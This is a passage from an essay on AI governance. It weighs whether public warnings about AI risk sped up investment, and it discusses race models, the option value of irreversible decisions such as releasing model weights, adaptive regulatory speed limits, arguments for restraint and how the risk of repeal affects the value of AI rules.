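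On May 24, 2023, Nvidia forecast quarterly sales more than 50% above what analysts had expected. Its customers had already placed their orders by May 30, when the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was roughly flat from 2022 to 2023, then rose by about half in 2024 and kept rising while AI safety was losing political favor. Data centers take time to plan, so some of the 2024 spending could be a delayed reaction to the warnings of 2023. But a delayed reaction to ChatGPT would produce the same pattern, and companies had far more reason to react to a product with 100 million users than to a letter asking them to stop.

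This makes it very unlikely that the 2023 warnings set off the boom. Earlier warnings may still have contributed, because they helped create the company that released ChatGPT. Attributing the investment to "products" therefore leaves out part of the influence of people who were worried about AI a decade earlier.

The same history suggests that one more warning now adds little investment. In 2010 it was news to a billionaire that AI might be the most important technology ever, but almost every investor in 2026 already knows this. Advocates of wider public awareness mostly want to teach people how dangerous AI could be and what governments could do about it, which many people still don't know. National security officials are the main group that warnings might still prompt to invest, since evidence of a dangerous new capability can persuade a government to acquire it.

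### Months lost, or a new competitor?

If early warnings moved the whole path of AI investment forward by six months, and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, then the world has about 58% more compute on any given date than it would have had otherwise. The difference in the number of chips would keep growing. But without the warnings, the world would still reach every level of compute, only six months later, and would end up with the same released models or close substitutes.

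In that case, people lose six months of preparation time. The net effect may be a small loss or even a gain, because the warnings also started the preparation earlier. If they brought a dangerous model forward by one year, but brought the safety research and rules needed to manage it forward by three, they added two years of preparation. Six months also matter much more just before a dangerous model arrives than they did in 2015.

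Creating a competitor is different, because the competitor keeps making decisions. Without OpenAI, Anthropic would probably not exist, and Google, which kept its chatbots from the public in 2021 and 2022, would have faced less pressure to release them. But Google had published the transformer design in 2017 for anyone to use, and Meta, Microsoft and several Chinese companies had the money to build on it. OpenAI may have brought the boom forward by a year or two, though that figure is a guess. Its lasting effect is more likely to be on how many companies compete and how much they distrust each other.

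### What the race model implies

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why the number of competitors and their distrust could matter. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

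When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*.

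The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Three teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

A third team makes disaster more likely in every column, and halving enmity makes it less likely. Information increases the danger because a leader who can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. But when capability and enmity are both low, making everything public can be safer than letting each team know only its own position. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

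The finding about information also rests on the assumption that the strongest team always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model and found that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, because competitors may learn that they are far apart and compete less hard. Public knowledge is more dangerous only in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory.

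In both models, "information" means knowledge of rivals' capabilities, although people sometimes use these results to argue against talking about AI risk. The teams already know exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, so neither model represents a campaign that persuades a careless developer that disaster is likelier than it thought. Warnings can do harm in the model by adding a team or increasing enmity, and a warning that China is close behind is more likely to have those effects than a warning that nobody can control superintelligence. EA Forum's *AI race* similarly argues that describing AI as a contest with one winner may itself be hazardous because it hinders cooperation.

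Other evidence also suggests that talk about rivals is the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a simulated race led people to choose unsafe development over safe development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. The Manhattan Project is the classic precedent. Albert Einstein helped warn President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that he later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

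Each new competitor also adds less risk as the number of competitors grows. In the first column of the table, going from two teams to three at full enmity adds 33 percentage points of risk, but going from nine to ten adds only about two. By this reckoning, helping to create OpenAI when DeepMind had few serious rivals added much more risk than inspiring another AI company would today.

### Would the rules have come anyway?

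Some AI governance measures would exist without warnings about catastrophe. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later. Colorado's AI law came from concern about discrimination. There is a stronger case that warnings about catastrophe led to Britain's AI Safety Institute and California's SB 53. The British government announced the institute at a summit on AI's most serious risks, five months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk. The center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53.

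The pause letter did not lead to a pause, but politicians still cite it. The forum user williamkiely points out that Bernie Sanders has quoted its central demand.

Warnings may only have made these gains happen sooner. Oversight returned in 2026 mainly in response to more capable models and safety failures, and might have returned without any campaign. Many of the policies rejected in the referendums Freitas-Groff studied also passed later. Anyone who discounts the harm of warnings because the investment would have happened anyway should give warnings less credit for the rules for the same reason.

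Institutions created early can still be very valuable. When dangerous models arrived in 2026, Britain and the United States already had staff who knew how to test them. Without the warnings of 2023, the two governments might not have started hiring them until 2026.

The fears of OpenAI's founders led them to plan restraints as well as a laboratory. According to founding emails that OpenAI published, Altman intended the bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed him. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

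## Does an irreversible effect deserve more weight than a reversible one?

An irreversible effect deserves extra weight if people are unsure whether it will be good and expect to know more later, because they won't be able to act on what they learn. In the 1970s, economists worked out how large that extra weight should be for choices such as whether to build on wild land. Their theory supports part of premise 4, that lasting effects deserve much more weight than temporary ones. It also gives a reason to adopt AI rules early, since a rule is easier to take back than a released model.

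### The value of waiting for evidence

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry studied the choice between preserving a piece of land and developing it. They showed that if development is permanent and people expect to learn more about the land's value, the case for waiting is stronger than it would appear from average outcomes alone.

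The reasoning also applies to a company that can publish a model's weights this year or wait until next year. In an invented example, publishing now brings 10 units of benefit this year. Next year a published model has a 60% chance of bringing 30 more units and a 40% chance of doing 40 units of harm, so its expected value that year is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 40 = 2.

| Choice | This year | Next year | Total |
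|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, and learn whether the model is dangerous | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Publish now, if the company could recall every copy | 10 | 18 | 28 |

If the company will learn nothing, waiting loses 10 units. If it will learn whether the model is dangerous, it can publish only if the model is safe, which makes next year worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Waiting is then better by 6 units.

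*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the general formula for option value. If A and B are the uncertain future values of the two choices, the option value is E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]), where E means the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the value of choosing after learning, and the second is the value of choosing now based on averages. In the example, the option value is 18 − 2 = 16. Option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

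The last row of the table shows how much irreversibility reduces the value of publishing now. If the company could recall every copy, it would publish at once, withdraw the model if it proved dangerous, and expect 28 units. Because it can't, it can expect only 12 units from publishing now, which is again a difference of 16.

The extra weight is therefore a definite amount, and other considerations can outweigh it. If publishing brought 20 units this year instead of 10, the company should publish now, because that would be worth 22 and waiting would be worth 18. A low chance of learning also favors publishing now. If the probability that useful evidence will arrive during the year is only *q*, waiting is worth 2 + 16*q*, which exceeds the original 12 from publishing now only when *q* is above 62.5%.

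Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". Some evidence about AI arrives that way, as when researchers study models that already exist. Other evidence appears only after millions of people have used a new model. If all evidence were of this second kind, the company would learn nothing by waiting.

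### When better information doesn't favor caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, tested how far the result extends. It always holds for all-or-nothing choices, where the prospect of better information never makes the irreversible option more attractive. It also holds for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for highways. The more the planner expects to learn, the less they should pave now.

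The result can fail when someone decides how much to save. Spending is irreversible because the money is gone. Better information about future investments is a reason to save more, because the person will be able to invest the money well. But it also lets the person expect to be richer later, which is a reason to spend more now. In Epstein's model, the second effect is larger if the person strongly dislikes uneven spending from year to year. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a company that has to order machines before it knows what its product will sell for.

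Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think these exceptions matter less than they seem. A small order of machines isn't always the flexible choice, because a company with more machines can vary its output more if workers can't easily replace machines. The company in the example does move toward flexibility when it expects to learn more, if flexibility is measured by the range of output.

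Narain and colleagues accept the savings exception but consider it a special case. Their simulations separated dislike of risk from dislike of uneven benefits, and only the second caused the failure. A version of this exception could arise with AI. A patient who will die this year without a new drug gains nothing from larger benefits later, so adding up benefits across years can hide the harm from delay.

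A newer paper, *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026), questions whether learning is always helpful. It studies systems that operate close to collapse, with no margin for error. In such systems, more precise information can make collapse more likely, because people act on it and their actions cause the collapse. For example, a government that learned exactly how close a rival was to a decisive AI system might abandon its precautions to build one first.

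The theory applies directly to publishing a model's weights, because that is close to an all-or-nothing act. Its implications are less certain for deciding how many data centers to build, which is a matter of degree.

### Rules can close options too

Climate economists have had to deal with irreversibility on both sides of a decision, a conflict Kolstad (1996) describes in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, so a society that expects to learn more may want to emit less now. But pollution-control equipment is a sunk cost, so the same society may want to buy less of it until it knows how serious the problem is.

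Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarizes an earlier model of Kolstad's that combines the two. In that model, faster learning lowers initial emissions if controlling pollution involves no sunk cost, but could raise or lower them if part of the cost is sunk.

A numerical example from Pindyck shows how strong the case for waiting to regulate can be. A policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton already in the environment does $20 of harm a year, but that figure may rise or fall. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy is worthwhile whenever the harm exceeds $16, and adopting it now would bring a net gain of about $0.5 billion. But the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait until the harm reaches $32. If the harm were twice as volatile, the threshold would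 be about $60.

The type of uncertainty also matters. In Pindyck's example, the uncertainty is about how much harm a given amount of pollution does. Saphores and Carr considered uncertainty about the environment itself and found that a government should cut emissions immediately when that uncertainty is large enough.

In Pindyck's example, the government has to commit the whole $2 billion and can never get it back. Most AI rules don't require that kind of commitment. A developer that has to publish a safety plan pays mainly for staff time, and the spending stops if the state repeals the law. Because a mistaken rule of this kind costs little to correct, a government that is unsure about AI has little reason to wait for complete evidence before adopting it. Ease of repeal is a weakness of rules in the asymmetry argument, but here it is a reason to adopt them early.

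Heavier rules can do permanent harm, as critics of nuclear regulation point out. If a ten-year ban on advanced AI delayed a cure for a disease, ending the ban wouldn't help the people who had died. The case for acting before the evidence is complete is therefore strongest for light rules and for limits on irreversible releases.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that decides in each period how far to develop or deploy a technology. The company can stay at the same level or go higher, but it can never go back. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which for certain. People learn about it both by scaling it up and as time passes.

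The company gains more than its share if the technology is good, or suffers less than society if it is bad, so it is too willing to take risks. It also knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator could respond with a tax, a permanent ceiling or a more complicated scheme.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator uses only what it knows to work out how far it would take the technology if it controlled the company, and makes that level the cap. The company pays nothing up to the cap and can't go above it. In the next period the regulator recalculates the cap with any new evidence.

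They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however willing it is to take risks. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than control the technology directly, so no policy can guarantee more than that. If the company knows more, it may stop below the cap. A company that is too willing to take risks stops there only when it sees a serious chance of bad news, and society benefits because it has more to lose.

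The other main result is that, with a finite number of possible technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with this guarantee. Time-consistent means that the regulator will never want to replace the policy with another that does at least as well in every case and better in some. Other policies with the same guarantee use the same cap but add payments below it, and the regulator would later want to change those payments.

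So a rule that people can change may be the right response to a technology that they can't reverse. A permanent cap would sacrifice the benefits if AI turned out to be safe. But the reason for changing the cap matters. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator raises it because evidence has come in, not because an election has replaced the regulator with someone who dislikes regulation.

In the model, the regulator wants what society wants and can enforce the cap perfectly, and there is only one company and no rival countries. Time consistency also holds only if the regulator's aims stay the same. A hostile successor could lift the cap for a single year, and the technology might rise to a level that no later regulator could bring down. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

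They are also unsure whether AI needs such a limit yet. They think the 2023 letter calling for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because developers have kept scaling up AI without significant harm and people have learned a great deal from it. But this evidence would be less reassuring if the harm from a more capable model came suddenly, since learning by doing is safe only while the mistakes are small enough to survive.

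### What restraint could gain and lose

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in March 2026. It supports "building the brakes", meaning that governments and companies should make themselves able to slow AI development in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. This creates option value, because a government able to slow AI development can still decide not to.

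Carlsmith also gives a rough test of how long a delay is worthwhile. If safe superintelligence would greatly reduce other causes of death and disaster, each year of delay exposes people to those dangers for another year. Carlsmith puts the average risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk that something other than AI destroys civilization's future at about 0.1% a year. By this test, delay is worth continuing while each additional year reduces the risk of losing control of AI by more than those amounts.

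Whether another year of delay is justified depends on how fast the risk is falling, not on how high it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety research during a delay would cut the risk from 20% to 17% in the first year, to 16.5% in the second and to 16.45% in the third. The first year passes both tests. The second passes only the test for civilization as a whole, and the third passes neither, even though the remaining risk is still very high. Carlsmith therefore warns against waiting for proof that AI is safe before proceeding.

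These thresholds assume perfect coordination. Even so, Carlsmith finds it easy to believe that the first few years of a delay would reduce the risk enough. Carlsmith would also prefer a series of checks to a single long pause, and each check would set standards for moving to the next level of capability. This is close to Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving cap.

Restraint would be hard to maintain. Countries might leave an agreement after a change of leadership, or keep improving their methods in secret. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, Carlsmith calculates, a rule-breaker with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Catching up would take longer if the halt slowed research. Carlsmith thinks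 a large coalition could probably keep dangerous systems from being built for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

Restraint may be more durable than the common description of an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma suggests. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by rushing whatever the other does. Carlsmith gives an example in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is waiting, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so it may be better to wait too. Countries that saw the danger this way would have some reason of their own to keep an agreement, but a leader who didn't believe in the danger would still have a reason to leave it.

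Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. A domestic regulator can approve models without building any, as an aviation regulator approves planes. No neutral body exists to do this between hostile countries, so an international effort might merge AI development into one project or rely on one country's military dominance. Enforcing limits on research could also require frightening levels of surveillance. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states that ignore the limits or use the delay to catch up. A badly designed effort could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

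Progress might also rebound once restraint ended, because companies could use chips and ideas that had accumulated in the meantime. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for cases where a technology jumped back to its earlier trend after limits on it ended. Data on warship tonnage seem to show such a jump for the US Navy between the world wars, and perhaps for Italy's, but not for those of the other great powers. The stronger the rebound, the less time a temporary rule would gain overall.

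### How much value does repeal risk remove?

As an illustration, suppose the next four years decide how AI turns out, and a campaign wins a rule that is certain to last through the first year. If the rule has an 80% chance of surviving each later year, its expected time in force is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.95 years. With a 50% chance, it is 1.88 years. Compared with a rule that lasts all four years, repeal risk removes 26% of the value in the first case and 53% in the second.

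Let *S* be the expected years in force, *b* the benefit of each year and *a* the share of the rule that is due to the campaign. The campaign also brings AI capabilities forward by *m* months, each of which does harm *h*. The campaign does more good than harm if:

*a* × *b* × *S* > *m* × *h*

The break-even point is *m* = *abS*/*h*. If the campaign deserves a quarter of the credit for the rule, and a year of the rule does as much good as eight months of acceleration does harm, the break-even points are as follows.

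| Yearly survival | Expected years in force | Value lost to repeal risk | Break-even acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 0% | 8.0 months |
| 96% | 3.77 | 6% | 7.5 months |
| 90% | 3.44 | 14% | 6.9 months |
| 80% | 2.95 | 26% | 5.9 months |
| 50% | 1.88 | 53% | 3.8 months |

A yearly repeal risk of 4% to 10%, shown in the 96% and 90% rows, seems reasonable for a new AI statute. The state policies in Freitas-Groff's referendum study lasted much longer than that risk would imply. For a law with this level of risk, the chance of repeal lowers the break-even point by about a month at most.

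Better estimates of *a* and *m* would help more in judging whether a campaign is worthwhile than a better estimate of how long the rule will last, because *a* and *m* are much less certain. If the campaign deserves 5% of the credit instead of 25%, the break-even point at 80% survival falls from 5.9 months to 1.2. The number of months is just as hard to estimate, though warnings since 2023 have probably added little to investment that was already coming.

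#### If the rise in capability is lasting

A campaign that helps create a new competitor could do harm every year, instead of losing a fixed number of months. If that harm is *c* units a year for *T* years, the campaign breaks even when *abS* = *cT*.

How much the difference in durability matters then depends on how many years count. The table shows how much more a permanent effect is worth than a repealable one that does the same amount each year.

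| Yearly survival of the rule | If four years matter | If twenty years matter |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 2.1 times | 10 times |

Premise 4 is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to develop slowly. Someone who expects the outcome to be decided in the next few years has much less reason to discount a rule because a government might repeal it in the 2030s. Many who worry most about irreversible AI development also expect it soon, so the asymmetry carries less weight for them than it first appears to.

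#### If a temporary rule prevents a permanent harm

The formula so far treats each year of a rule as equally useful, with no benefit lasting beyond that year. But a rule that stops a release prevents something Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse, so even a short-lived rule can have a permanent benefit.

Suppose that in each year without a rule there is a 10% chance that someone releases a dangerous model's weights, and that after four years better defenses will make such a release harmless. Without a rule, the chance of a harmful release is 34%. A rule that is sure to last four years reduces it to zero. A rule with an 80% chance of surviving from each year to the next has only a 51% chance of lasting all four, but it still reduces the chance of a harmful release to about 10%, which is 72% of the reduction from the rule that is sure to last.

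The rule lowers the chance of release by 24.7 percentage points, so if *D* is the harm from a release, the break-even point becomes *m* = 0.247*aD*/*h*. If *a* is again 25% and a release is as harmful as 100 months of acceleration, the campaign could bring capabilities forward by about six months before it did more harm than good. At 50% yearly survival, the limit would be a little under four months.

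This result depends on people using the four years to prepare defenses. If nobody did, the danger would be just as great when the rule ended, and the rule would only have postponed the release.

### Rules that lapse when they are needed

The best reply on behalf of the asymmetry argument is that a rule is less likely to survive the years when it matters most, whereas the calculations above assume that its chances are the same in every year. A rule that costs companies nothing can last for years, but when it is about to stop a company from releasing a valuable model, or a government from matching a rival, powerful people have a reason to remove it. If so, calculations that use the rule's average chance of survival overstate its value.

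Suppose a rule does 1 unit of good in each of three quiet years and 20 units in the fourth year, when a dangerous model is ready. The table compares a rule that has the same chance of surviving every year with one that is very likely to survive each year until the fourth, when its chance falls to 20%.

| | Same risk every year | Risk concentrated in the critical year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in force in years 1 to 4 | 100%, 80%, 64%, 51% | 100%, 95%, 90%, 18% |
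| Expected years in force | 2.95 | 3.03 |
| Expected benefit, out of a possible 23 | 12.7 | 6.5 |

The second rule lasts slightly longer on average but does only half as much good. Counting repeals would not show this, and neither would the long records of ordinary laws and agencies, most of which never face a single year that matters so much.

The AI rules adopted since 2023 provide some evidence for this pattern. Governments moved to repeal the chip diffusion rule, replace Colorado's AI act and delay the EU's requirements for high-risk uses, all before companies had to comply. As its models were becoming much more capable, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally.

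Danger also seems to strengthen rules. The return of federal testing and the White House accord both followed alarming developments in 2026, and Carlsmith expects political will to grow as AI affects more people's lives. But the testing and the accord are both voluntary, so a company could withdraw just when complying might delay an important product.

How much this reply matters depends on when a rule brings its benefits. A promise to stop before building something dangerous is useful only if it holds in the critical year, which is also when breaking it is most tempting. A law that makes companies protect their model weights from theft, or pays for government experts who can recognize a dangerous model, brings much of its benefit before then. Even if a government repealed such a law in the critical year, companies would already have better security and officials would already know more about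 the danger.
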